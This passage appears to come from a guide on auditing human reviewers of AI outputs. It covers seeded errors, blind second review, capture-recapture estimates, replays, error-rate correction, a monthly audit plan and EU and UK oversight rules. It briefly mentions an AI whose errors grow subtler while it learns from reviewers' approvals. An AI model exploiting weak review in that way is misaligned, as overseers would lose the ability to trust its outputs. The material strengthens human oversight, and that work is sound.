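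Veterans have more reason to appeal when they think the Board made a mistake, which would explain part of this gap. The court and the attorneys also apply different standards. The attorneys count only errors they consider undebatable, while about three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back were that the Board had not adequately explained its findings. An AI team that compares two reversal rates should check that both reviewers count the same things as errors.

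The success rate of appeals is also a poor guide to changes in how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose customers challenge 30% of the wrong outputs that reviewers approve and 0.1% of the sound ones. In case A, they challenge 30 wrong outputs and about ten sound ones, so 76% of challenges succeed. In case B, they challenge 180 wrong outputs and nine sound ones, so 95% succeed. Reviewers miss six times as many errors in case B, but the success rate is high in both cases. The number of successful challenges does rise sixfold, but that is informative only if customers are equally willing to complain in both periods.

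Appeals can leave out one type of mistake almost completely. On a social media platform, someone whose post a moderator removes has a reason to appeal, but someone who might have been harmed by a post the moderator left up may never learn there was a decision to challenge. Appeals there would mostly test removals, which correspond to corrections, and would reveal little about what moderators missed.

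### How many approvals to check

Distinguishing case B from the first period takes about 380 approvals from each period, by the formula used earlier for seeded errors. Case C takes about 1,200, and case A about 1,900. The equivalent numbers of seeds were 23 for case B and 39 for case C. Random samples have to be larger because most approvals are sound, so the second reviewer mostly checks outputs with nothing wrong. But the team learns the AI's error rate as well as the catch rate, and it doesn't have to guess what real errors look like.

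Sometimes the second reviewer finds no errors. If a share *m* of approvals is wrong, the chance that *n* random approvals contain no errors is (1 − *m*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, so a team that finds no errors can be 95% confident that *m* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Finding no errors in 500 approvals would therefore mean that at most about 0.6% of approvals are wrong. With a correction rate of 4%, the AI's error rate would be at most 4.6% and the catch rate at least 87%. Finding no errors in 50 approvals would mean only that *m* is below about 6%, which does little to rule out case B.

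### Hiding the first decision

A second reviewer who knows the first one's decision may simply agree with it. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a randomised trial with 149 specialists who diagnose skin biopsies. Each judged 18 biopsies and then, at least a year later, judged the same 18 again. The second time, the researchers included another specialist's diagnosis with some of the biopsies, and it was always either more or less severe than the participant's own earlier diagnosis.

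Participants were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their diagnosis when they saw a more severe prior diagnosis as when they saw none (95% interval 1.34 to 1.73), and 1.38 times as likely to lower it when they saw a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59). Some switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The pattern was similar among specialists who had said prior diagnoses did not influence them at all, so telling second reviewers to ignore the first decision is unlikely to be enough.

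Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, found a more extreme effect in a small pilot. They showed radiologists a random number and described it as a colleague's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram showed cancer. In the second of their two studies, 15 radiologists did no better than guessing when they saw these numbers. Without the numbers, the same radiologists had a 71% chance of rating a mammogram with cancer above one without. However, they also had to give their own estimate before they saw the image, which may have increased the number's influence, and they saw some images for only a fifth of a second.

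Evidence from ordinary practice suggests a smaller effect. In English breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for more tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. (These figures are for first screenings.) When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second wanted to call the woman back about 2.3% of the time either way.

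If AI review worked the same way, second reviewers who saw the first decision would judge too few corrections needless, but they would reverse approvals at almost the same rate. That would help, because *m* depends on the approvals, but it is uncertain. The centres chose whether to hide decisions, and even first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, behaved slightly differently at the centres that hid them. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers when decisions were hidden and 76% when they were visible.

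Other information about a case can also influence a second reviewer. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes framing bias, in which the wording of a question unduly influences the radiologist. For example, if the request for a scan mentions probable Crohn's disease, the radiologist may attribute a bowel mass to Crohn's and discount the possibility of cancer. A senior reviewer who knows that a customer complained may similarly expect to find an error and judge the first reviewer too harshly.

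In a blind second review of AI outputs, the second reviewer should see the AI's original output without the first reviewer's edits, comments or decision. The team should also mix approved and corrected outputs, because second reviewers who saw only approvals would soon know what the first reviewer had decided. Mixing also makes errors more common, which should help second reviewers find them. In case B, a mix of 500 approvals and 100 corrections would contain about 131 errors. The team then has to calculate the reversal rates for approvals and corrections separately, because the mix differs from that of ordinary work.

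### Peer review in radiology

In the American College of Radiology's long-running RADPEER programme, a second physician re-reads a random share of examinations. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* reports that the two readings typically differ in less than 10% of cases, and that most differences don't matter clinically. The second physician can see the first reading and may be a subordinate of the person who made it. Re-reading 5% of just five types of examination would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year.

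*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports a common criticism of RADPEER and similar schemes, that second readers find fault less often than expected. In blinded research, radiologists have sometimes disagreed in 30% of cases or more. Some people attribute the lower rates in practice to a reluctance to criticise colleagues, but research studies also include more abnormal images and ask about more kinds of finding, which gives readers more to disagree about. Similarly, in AI review, *m* can fall because the AI makes fewer errors, even if reviewers don't catch a larger share of them. Without also calculating *s*, the team can't treat a low reversal rate for approvals as proof that first reviewers were careful.

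Reversal rates are higher when the second reader supervises the first. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, consultants' final reports differed from trainees' provisional ones in 14% of 1,250 CT scans, with major differences in 6%. Trainees probably make more mistakes than qualified radiologists, but consultants also have less reason to hesitate before correcting a trainee than a colleague.

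### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side usually has to give the other the documents that are relevant to the other side's requests. Lawyers call these documents responsive. The search can involve millions of documents, so lawyers use software to decide which ones people should read. Recall, the share of responsive documents that the search finds, corresponds to the catch rate. Elusion corresponds to *m*, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines it as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

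A sample of 2,399 documents can estimate elusion to within two percentage points, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399", according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules*. But a small uncertainty about elusion can leave a large uncertainty about recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. In case A, a second review of 2,400 approvals would typically put the missed-error rate between 0.7% and 1.5%, but the catch rate could still be between 73% and 86%.

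Many legal teams also take their sample from the wrong place. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by an association of legal discovery specialists, gives an invented example with five million documents:

| | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked them responsive | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| People marked them non-responsive | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
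| Nobody reviewed them | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

A team that sampled only the unreviewed documents would assume that people had made no mistakes, and would estimate recall at 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, the estimate is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. People had read and wrongly rejected most of the missed documents.

ACEDS also quotes a real comparison from June 2026 by the law firm Redgrave. A sample of the documents the software had set aside contained nothing responsive, so the tool reported 100% recall. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions, and recall was 64%. Even for the unreviewed documents alone, the sample didn't justify a figure of 100%, because by the rule of three, finding nothing in 2,000 out of four million documents is compatible with up to 6,000 responsive ones. The article's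 writer advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Something similar can happen when software approves routine AI outputs and people review only the rest. The organisation then has to sample both groups and weight each result by the group's size.

Some courts have required a design similar to the blind mixed pile described above. In a 2018 case about chicken prices, the court ordered one blind set of 500 responsive documents, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed, according to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), in a case brought by peanut farmers, required an expert to judge 300 documents marked responsive in the review and up to 2,500 rejected ones, without knowing which were which. The court treated recall of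 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but also wanted to know whether the missed documents contained anything new or important. An AI team should also check how important its missed errors are, since ten wrong dosages matter more than 50 clumsy sentences.

These checks matter more now that AI makes some of the decisions itself. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, describe a lawsuit against LinkedIn in which an AI tool made the final decisions about documents, while people checked samples of each type. In June 2026 the court refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific fault in what they had received, even though elusion estimates are one of the main ways to discover such a fault. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of training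 documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive.

### When second reviewers make mistakes

So far the calculations have assumed that second reviewers are always right. If they catch only 80% of the errors that remain among the approvals, and never overturn a sound one, the results are:

| | True error rate | Estimated error rate | True catch rate | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
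| First period | 10% | 9.6% | 80% | 83% |
| Case A | 5% | 4.8% | 80% | 83% |
| Case B | 10% | 8.8% | 40% | 45% |
| Case C | 8% | 7.2% | 50% | 56% |

The estimates make both the AI and its first reviewers look better than they are, but the cases are still easy to tell apart. A team that knows the 80% figure, for example from giving seeded errors to its senior reviewers too, can correct the bias by dividing the reversal rate by 0.8.

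Second reviewers who overturn sound approvals can cause a larger distortion. If they catch a share *S* of the remaining errors and wrongly overturn a share *F* of the sound approvals, the reversal rate is

*mS* + (1 − *m*)*F*

With *S* = 80% and *F* = 1%, the reversal rate in case A is 1.8%, although *m* is only 1.0%. Over half of the reversals would be mistakes, and that share grows as missed errors become rarer.

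In breast screening, reversals can far outnumber missed cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that first readers called back 2,928 of 99,013 women, 616 of whom had cancer. Second readers called back another 612 women, overturning 0.64% of the first readers' "normal" decisions, and found 82 more cancers, equal to 0.09% of those decisions. A callback is only a request for more tests, so the other 530 were not necessarily unreasonable. But counting every reversal as a missed cancer would have overestimated the number missed more than sevenfold.

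A team can reduce this problem by having a third person or a group settle each disagreement. In the English screening programme, 13 centres used a third reader and 33 used a group of two or more. Some cases will stay doubtful. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* found that experts' second opinions made the diagnosis of 240 skin lesions more reliable but did not eliminate misclassification. Settling disagreements also can't correct errors that both reviewers missed, because those errors produce no disagreement.

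### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching more. If many fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch must have been a large share of the population. Software engineers use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it.

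Suppose two people independently review the same random set of AI outputs. One finds 60 errors and the other finds 50, with 40 errors on both lists. The first person found 40 of the second person's 50 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 60 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 75. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors on the two lists and *b* on both,

total = *n*₁*n*₂/*b* = 60 × 50/40 = 75

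Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, so about five remain unseen. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version of the estimate that works better in small samples, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*b* + 1) − 1, which gives a total of 74.9 here. The estimate is quite uncertain, since the 95% interval extends to about 81 errors, which would leave 11 unseen.

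This method doesn't require the second reviewer to always be right. It requires a record of which errors each person found, not just how many, and the reviewers must not see each other's work. If the second person copied ten more errors from the first person's list, the lists would have 60 errors each and share 50. The estimated total would fall to 72, and only two errors would seem to remain undetected.

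Independence also requires that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. This is rarely true, because some errors are hard for everyone. In the earlier example with 700 obvious errors and 300 hidden ones, reviewers caught 95% of the obvious errors and 45% of the hidden ones. Two such reviewers, working separately, would each find 800 errors, and about 692 of these would be found by both. The formula gives an estimate of 924 total errors instead of 1,000. Together the reviewers would have found about 908, so the estimate implies that around 17 remain, when the true number is over 90.

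The shared errors are mostly obvious ones, which makes the two lists overlap more than they would if all errors were equally hard. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two reviewers' average catch rates and *k* is the covariance between their chances of catching each error, the estimate is too low by the factor

*s*₁*s*₂/(*s*₁*s*₂ + *k*)

The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for one reviewer to catch also tend to be hard for the other. In the extreme case, neither reviewer can recognise a certain kind of error. If the AI had made 25 such errors in the example with 60 and 50, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 75, but the true total would be 100.

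Two reviewers with the same training are likely to share blind spots, and so are two AI reviewers built on the same model. Reviewers with different expertise are a better choice, though the estimate becomes too high if each tends to find what the other misses. A team can also apply the formula to each type of error separately. This would give the right totals of 700 and 300 in the example with obvious and hidden errors, but it requires someone who knows how to sort the errors.

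Adding reviewers also helps. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for some errors being harder to find than others. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, more than most organisations could assign to everyday review. With two reviewers, the estimate is best read as a likely minimum.

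### Complacent senior reviewers

Senior reviewers check outputs that someone has already approved, so they see even fewer errors than the first reviewers do. They can become complacent too, which lowers the reversal rate even if the approved outputs are no better. Suppose that in case C they catch 80% of the remaining errors in the first period but only 40% in the later one. If they re-read every approval, they would find 160 of 200 missed errors in the first period and 160 of 400 in the later one. The reversal rate would fall slightly, from 1.74% to 1.67%, although twice as many errors had got past the first reviewers. The formulas would show the AI's error rate falling from 9.6% to 5.6%, when it had actually fallen from 10% to 8%.

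Second reviewers may check less carefully when the first reviewer is good. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes an earlier experiment in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer had been less reliable. In another experiment, people who could see a reliable partner's ratings checked much less while they also had other tasks.

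In Cymek's own experiments, people searched for letters in simulated mammograms and had no other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. The partner's marks were scripted to miss all nine targets in the last quarter of the images. Second inspectors found about three of them, about as many as people who worked alone. When second inspectors could not see any marks, they showed no sign of reduced effort. The groups had only about 20 people each, but together with the earlier experiments, these results suggest that the risk is greatest for senior staff who fit second reviews around other work and can see that a trusted colleague has already approved the output.

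Senior reviewers may also have reasons not to find errors. Daniel Ho and colleagues studied nearly 600,000 cases at the Board of Veterans' Appeals from 2003 to 2016, when its quality reviewers reported accuracy of 91% to 95%. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) reports that when veterans appealed decisions these reviewers had passed, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Appeals would tend to pick out errors the reviewers had missed, so this rate alone doesn't prove that they were lenient. But the Board had chosen cases for quality review at random, and the reviewed cases were appealed and sent back about as often as the others. This could be partly because judges were free to ignore the errors that quality reviewers pointed out. Ho and colleagues concluded that the Board counted errors so deferentially that its accuracy figure was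 inflated.

An AI team can run the same test on its own senior reviewers. Suppose that in case B the senior reviewers re-read 500 random approvals a month for six months and fix the errors they find, and that one in ten of the remaining errors later comes to light. The team would expect about 19 later defects among 3,000 approvals the senior reviewers did not re-read. Of the 3,000 they did re-read, it would expect about four later defects if they caught 80% of the errors, and about 19 if they caught none.

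## Combining the measurements to find the cause

A team that relies on seeded errors alone can still misread a falling correction rate. If reviewers catch as many seeded errors as before, the AI may have improved, or it may now make errors unlike the seeded ones. Second review and replay both help to distinguish these cases. In a replay, reviewers see old outputs again without knowing they are old.

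### The pattern each explanation produces

The table shows what the team in the running example would find under six explanations for the fall from 8% to 4%. The seeds are a fixed set that resembles the AI's errors in the first period. The last column gives the share of first-period outputs that today's reviewers correct. In this simplified version, reviewers never change sound outputs and second reviewers are always right.

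| | Correction rate | Fixed seeds caught | Approvals that are wrong | Old outputs corrected in a replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 8% | 80% | 2.2% | – |
| Fewer errors (case A) | 4% | 80% | 1.0% | 8% |
| Inattention (case B) | 4% | 40% | 6.3% | 4% |
| Both (case C) | 4% | 50% | 4.2% | 5% |
| Subtler errors | 4% | 80% | 6.3% | 8% |
| Easier cases | 4% | 80% | 1.0% | 8% |
| Looser standards | 4% | 80% of factual errors, 0% of wording errors | 1.0% by the new standard, 6.3% by the old | 4% |

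In the row for subtler errors, the AI still makes 1,000 errors a month, but they are harder to see, so equally careful reviewers catch only 40% of them. The fixed seeds and the replay both correctly indicate that reviewers are as good as before. A team without a second review would probably conclude that the AI had improved, even though three times as many errors reach users.

Easier cases produce the same four figures as a better AI. The team can tell the two apart by calculating the correction rate for each type of case. In the earlier example, reviewers corrected 1.6% of simple outputs and 14.4% of complex ones both before and after the mix changed. If the AI had improved, at least one of those rates would have fallen. This works only if the types are narrow enough, since the "complex" cases may themselves have become easier.

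The last row assumes that half of the first period's errors were awkward wording, which the team has since stopped correcting. A replay alone can't distinguish this from inattention, because reviewers correct only 4% of the old outputs in both cases. Seeded errors can, if the team records the type of each one. Inattentive reviewers would probably miss more factual errors too, while reviewers with a looser standard ignore only the wording. Second reviewers also need to know which standard to apply, or the team won't be able to interpret their results.

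Real changes will often combine several rows. For example, if the catch rate for fixed seeds falls a little but wrong approvals rise a lot, reviewers may be checking less while the AI's errors are becoming subtler.

### Replaying old outputs

For a replay, the team needs a random sample of outputs from the earlier period, as they were before anyone corrected them. It removes dates and model names, mixes the old outputs with a random sample of new ones, and puts them all in the ordinary review queue. Both current reviewers and fresh ones judge them, and the fresh reviewers should have similar qualifications but no experience reviewing this AI.

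The table shows three comparisons and the correction rates they would give, if fresh reviewers catch 80% of errors.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old outputs, first review and replay | Change in the reviewers or their working conditions | 8% and 8% | 8% and 4% | 8% and 5% |
| Current reviewers, old and new outputs | Change in the outputs | 8% and 4% | 4% and 4% | 5% and 4% |
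| New outputs, current and fresh reviewers | Effect of experience with this AI | 4% and 4% | 4% and 8% | 4% and 6.4% |

In case C, the first comparison shows the correction rate falling from 8% to 5% on the same outputs, so the reviewers account for that part of the drop. The rest, from 5% to 4%, comes from the outputs.

The second comparison can't show whether the AI or the tasks changed, because new outputs usually concern new tasks. To find out, the team can have the current AI redo the old tasks and compare its outputs with the old ones. The AI would make fewer errors than before if it had improved, but just as many if it had only been given easier work.

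If current and fresh reviewers both correct only 4% of the old outputs, experience with the AI is an unlikely cause. A change that affects all reviewers, such as a looser written standard, a longer queue or a new review screen, is more plausible.

The replay needs about 550 old and 550 new outputs to distinguish correction rates of 8% and 4%, by the formula used earlier for seeds. Distinguishing 5% from 4% would require about 6,700 of each. A replay can therefore reveal the reviewers' decline in case C, but it will usually miss the AI's modest improvement. A direct test with known answers is better for detecting that improvement.

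Sampling only outputs that reviewers once corrected may save effort, but it would exaggerate any decline. In the earlier example with obvious and hidden errors, reviewers caught 80% of errors overall. If they reviewed those caught errors again just as carefully, they would catch only about 87%, because some of the original catches were lucky. A team that expected 100% would mistake the shortfall for a decline.

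Several other things can spoil a replay:

- **Memory.** A reviewer may remember an output or the complaint that followed it. Each old output should go to someone who has not seen it. The trial with skin biopsies left at least a year between readings, but few teams can wait that long.
- **Obsolete tasks.** An answer about a refund policy may have been right in January and wrong in June. The team should show reviewers the rules and documents that applied at the time, or drop the task. Dropping many tasks would make the sample less representative.
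- **Recognisable style.** Older models may write longer answers or favour certain phrases, and reviewers who recognise the old model may check it more carefully. Rewriting the outputs could remove clues to their errors, so it is safer to ask reviewers afterwards to guess which outputs were old. If they guess well, the comparison is doubtful.
- **Unusual care.** Reviewers may try harder if they notice the replay. The new outputs provide a check, because reviewers should correct about as many of them as they do in ordinary work.

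A team can replay old outputs only if it has stored them. A random sample of 600 outputs a month, each stored in its original form with its task and source documents, would be enough for most later comparisons, though personal data may limit how long the team can keep them.

### Estimating the error rate

With a catch rate from the seeds and a false-correction rate from outputs that specialists have verified as sound, the team can work back from the correction rate to the AI's error rate. Rearranging the formula from the first section, *c* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, gives

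*p* = (*c* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical tests that sometimes miss a disease or wrongly detect one. In that setting, *s* is the test's sensitivity and *f* is one minus its specificity. AI developers now use the same correction when one model grades another's answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes.

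Suppose that reviewers in case C also change 1% of sound outputs, so the correction rate is 4.92%. With *s* = 50% and *f* = 1%, the estimated error rate is 3.92%/49%, or 8%, which is correct. If the seeds were too easy and reviewers caught 60% of them, the estimate would be 3.92%/59%, or 6.6%. This would overstate both the AI's improvement and the reviewers' care.

Small errors in *f* matter even more, because *f* applies to sound outputs, which are the large majority. With *s* at 50%, raising *f* from zero to 2% lowers the estimate from 9.8% to 6.1%.

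Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the uncertainty. If *n* is the number of ordinary outputs, *a* the number of seeds and *b* the number of verified sound outputs, the variance of the estimate is

[*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*a* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*b*] / (*s* − *f*)²

The three terms in brackets are the contributions of the correction rate, the catch rate and the false-correction rate. Suppose the team has 10,000 ordinary outputs, and reviewers caught 25 of 50 seeds and changed two of 200 verified outputs. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.5% to 11.5%, which includes both the 5% error rate of case A and the 10% of case B. The correction rate contributes only about 6% of the variance, so a longer log would barely narrow the interval. With 200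 seeds and 1,000 verified outputs, it would narrow to 6.2–9.8%.

The same team could still be fairly sure that its reviewers have become worse at catching errors of this kind, even before it knows whether the AI has become better. Catching 25 of 50 seeds gives an interval of 37% to 63% for the catch rate, well below 80%.

Medical studies show how much this uncertainty can matter. Edwards and colleagues estimated HIV prevalence among pregnant women in an East African survey in which 5.3% of rapid tests were positive. The data on false positives came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test* (2020) reports that allowing for test errors in an antibody survey in Santa Clara, California, widened the interval from 1.11%–1.97% to 0.20%–3.50%.

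The formula is an approximation, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that intervals based on it perform poorly. A bootstrap is a common alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. It then drew 10,000 random sets of plausible values for the model's sensitivity, its specificity and the share of similar pairs, recalculated the estimate for each set, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates. A spreadsheet could do the same for *c*, *s* and *f*.

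The estimate can also be negative, as it would be if reviewers changed 6% of the verified sound outputs but only 4.92% of ordinary ones. This can happen by chance in a small sample or because the verified outputs don't resemble ordinary work. If *s* and *f* are equal, the formula divides by zero. Reviewers then reject wrong and sound outputs equally often, so their corrections contain no information about the AI.

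It is also a mistake to measure the catch rate once and reuse it. A team that assumed *s* = 80% in both periods of case B would calculate that the AI's error rate had halved from 10% to 5%, although it had not changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that a developer who uses one set of calibration data to compare two models has to justify assuming that the AI grader judges both equally well. The paper also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

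### When seeds and second review disagree

The seeds and the second review should roughly agree about how many approvals are wrong. Missed errors make up *p*(1 − *s*) of all outputs and approvals make up 1 − *c*, so the expected missed-error rate is

*m* = *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*)

The share of approvals that are wrong is one minus the negative predictive value in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. In the example, a catch rate of 50% predicts that 4.2% of approvals are wrong. The 60% catch rate on the easy seeds predicts 2.8%.

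Suppose the second reviewers check 1,000 approvals over two months and find that 42 are wrong, or 4.2%. The team should first ask whether chance could explain the gap between this rate and the predicted one. If the 60% catch rate comes from 50 seeds, the true catch rate could be from 46% to 72%, which would put the predicted missed-error rate between about 4.9% and 1.6%. The observed 4.2% falls within that range, so the measurements don't conflict yet, and the team needs more seeds before it looks for an explanation.

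If the second review keeps finding more errors than expected from the seeds, the seeds may be too easy, or reviewers may have learned to recognise them. The second reviewers may also be overturning sound approvals or applying a stricter standard. A third person should judge a sample of the reversals without knowing who made which decision. If most reversals were right, the team should trust the second review and use the errors it found to make better seeds.

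If the second review finds fewer errors than the seed results predict, the second reviewers may be missing errors too. The team can test this by giving them seeds of their own. If they catch nearly all of those, the first reviewers' seeds are probably harder to catch than the AI's real errors.

Second review is usually the better guide to how many errors reach users, because it is based on real errors. It can also estimate the AI's error rate more precisely. Checking 500 approvals and 100 corrections would put the error rate in the example between about 6.3% and 9.7%, if the second reviewers are right. Seeds are more useful for tracking the catch rate from month to month, because their difficulty can stay constant while the AI changes. If the two measurements disagree, the team should act on the worse figure until it has resolved the disagreement, because users would be harmed if the better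 figure turned out to be wrong.

### A monthly audit

The plan below is for a team that reviews 10,000 outputs a month and starts with a catch rate of 80% for both sets of seeds.

| Part of the audit | Items | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds from a fixed set | 40 a month | Reviewers catch 26 or fewer |
| Seeds made from the AI's recent errors | 40 a month | Reviewers catch 26 or fewer |
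| Verified sound outputs | 100 a month | The share that reviewers change shifts over several months |
| Blind second review | 500 approvals and 100 corrections a month | 19 or more approvals prove wrong |
| Replay | 550 old and 550 new outputs | After another part raises an alarm, or before reducing review |

Apart from the replay, the audit adds 780 reviews a month, or about 8%. If an ordinary review takes three minutes, a second review six, and preparing a seed 15, it adds about 89 hours a month to 500 hours of ordinary review, or about 18%. Second reviews can supply some of the seeds and verified sound outputs. A team with fewer outputs needs samples nearly as large, so one with only 1,000 outputs a month would do better to run the audit each quarter.

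The alarm goes off if reviewers catch 26 or fewer of the 40 seeds. The chance of this is about 2% if the catch rate stays at 80%, about 30% if it drops to 70%, and about 98% if it drops to 50%. The second review would almost certainly raise an alarm in case B, but has only about a 70% chance of raising one in case C in any one month. Adding up three months of results makes smaller declines easier to detect.

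With three such alarms, a team where nothing has changed has about an even chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After an alarm, the team should therefore take a larger sample before blaming the reviewers. A severe missed error needs attention regardless of the totals. The team should also investigate when the correction rate rises or falls by more than a quarter. It should first check the dates of any changes to the model, the cases or the review screen.

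What the team does next depends on the diagnosis:

- **Fewer errors.** The team can consider reviewing less, but it should base the decision on the AI's error rate instead of the correction rate. In case A, 1,000 reviewed outputs contain ten errors after review, while 1,000 unreviewed ones would contain 50. Seeds and second review should continue on whatever people still check.
- **Inattention.** Shorter queues, regular breaks and fewer competing duties are more promising than telling people to concentrate. The team should also recheck recent approvals where a mistake could do serious harm. If fresh reviewers do much better on the same workload, rotating staff may help.
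- **Both.** The AI's improvement doesn't justify less review while more errors reach users than before. The team should deal with the reviewers' decline first.
- **Subtler errors.** The team should make outputs easier to check or bring in specialists. If the AI learns from reviewers' approvals, the team should stop using those approvals as rewards until it has checked them.
- **Easier cases.** The team should report results by case type and keep enough reviewers for the complex cases that may return.
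- **Looser standards.** If the change was deliberate, the team should start a new baseline. If standards drifted, reviewers can compare their decisions on a shared set of examples and agree on a written rule.

### What the rules ask for

Neither the EU nor the UK rules require an audit like this, though both expect human review to have a real effect. The AI Act's current rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to understand a system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias. The rule sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention seeded errors.

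These duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the AI Act after delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Many tools that draft customer replies or code would not count as high-risk.

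Article 14 requires a double check only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This resembles a second review, but it covers only matches, so it can prevent false identifications and will not find people the system missed.

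Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a warning about automation bias should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also point out that providers have the duty to enable awareness of the bias, although the organisations that use a system control workload, training and other causes of it. Article 26 separately requires those organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

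Proving a violation would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision rarely shows automation bias and that recreating the conditions afterwards would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine records, including the times of decisions, but earlier sections showed how ambiguous such records can be. An organisation with a year of seeded catch rates would have much better evidence, though that evidence could help or harm its case.

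Some of the duties concern outcomes with no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe an AI that selects job candidates, whose provider considers the results fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the AI picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but a human overseer might still judge the process fair. A team can't measure how often reviewers catch unfair outputs until it decides whose definition of fairness to use. The World Economic Forum article on oversight proposes a more basic test, in which reviewers must demonstrate that they can override the system.

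Under UK data protection law, a significant decision about a person, such as whether they receive a loan or a job, counts as solely automated if nobody is meaningfully involved in it. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. Under the regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result, every time they make a decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough. If a lender in case A went from reviewing every decision to reviewing a random half, the other half would therefore become solely automated, even if the AI had really improved.

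The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that many employers believed people were making their hiring decisions when the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a manager looked closely at candidates a tool had rated green but only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. A single catch rate could hide this problem, so an audit of hiring should include strong candidates with wrongly low scores and report separately how often reviewers catch those errors.

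The guidance for auditors is closer to the plan above. Under the ICO's *Human review*, organisations should log overrides and the reasons for them, document sample sizes and acceptable error rates, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation provides "deliberately misleading information" if the human disagrees with the AI. It is unclear whether this means testing if reviewers stand by a correct objection under pressure, or is a loose description of planting wrong outputs. The guidance doesn't explain how many tests to run or how to interpret the results.

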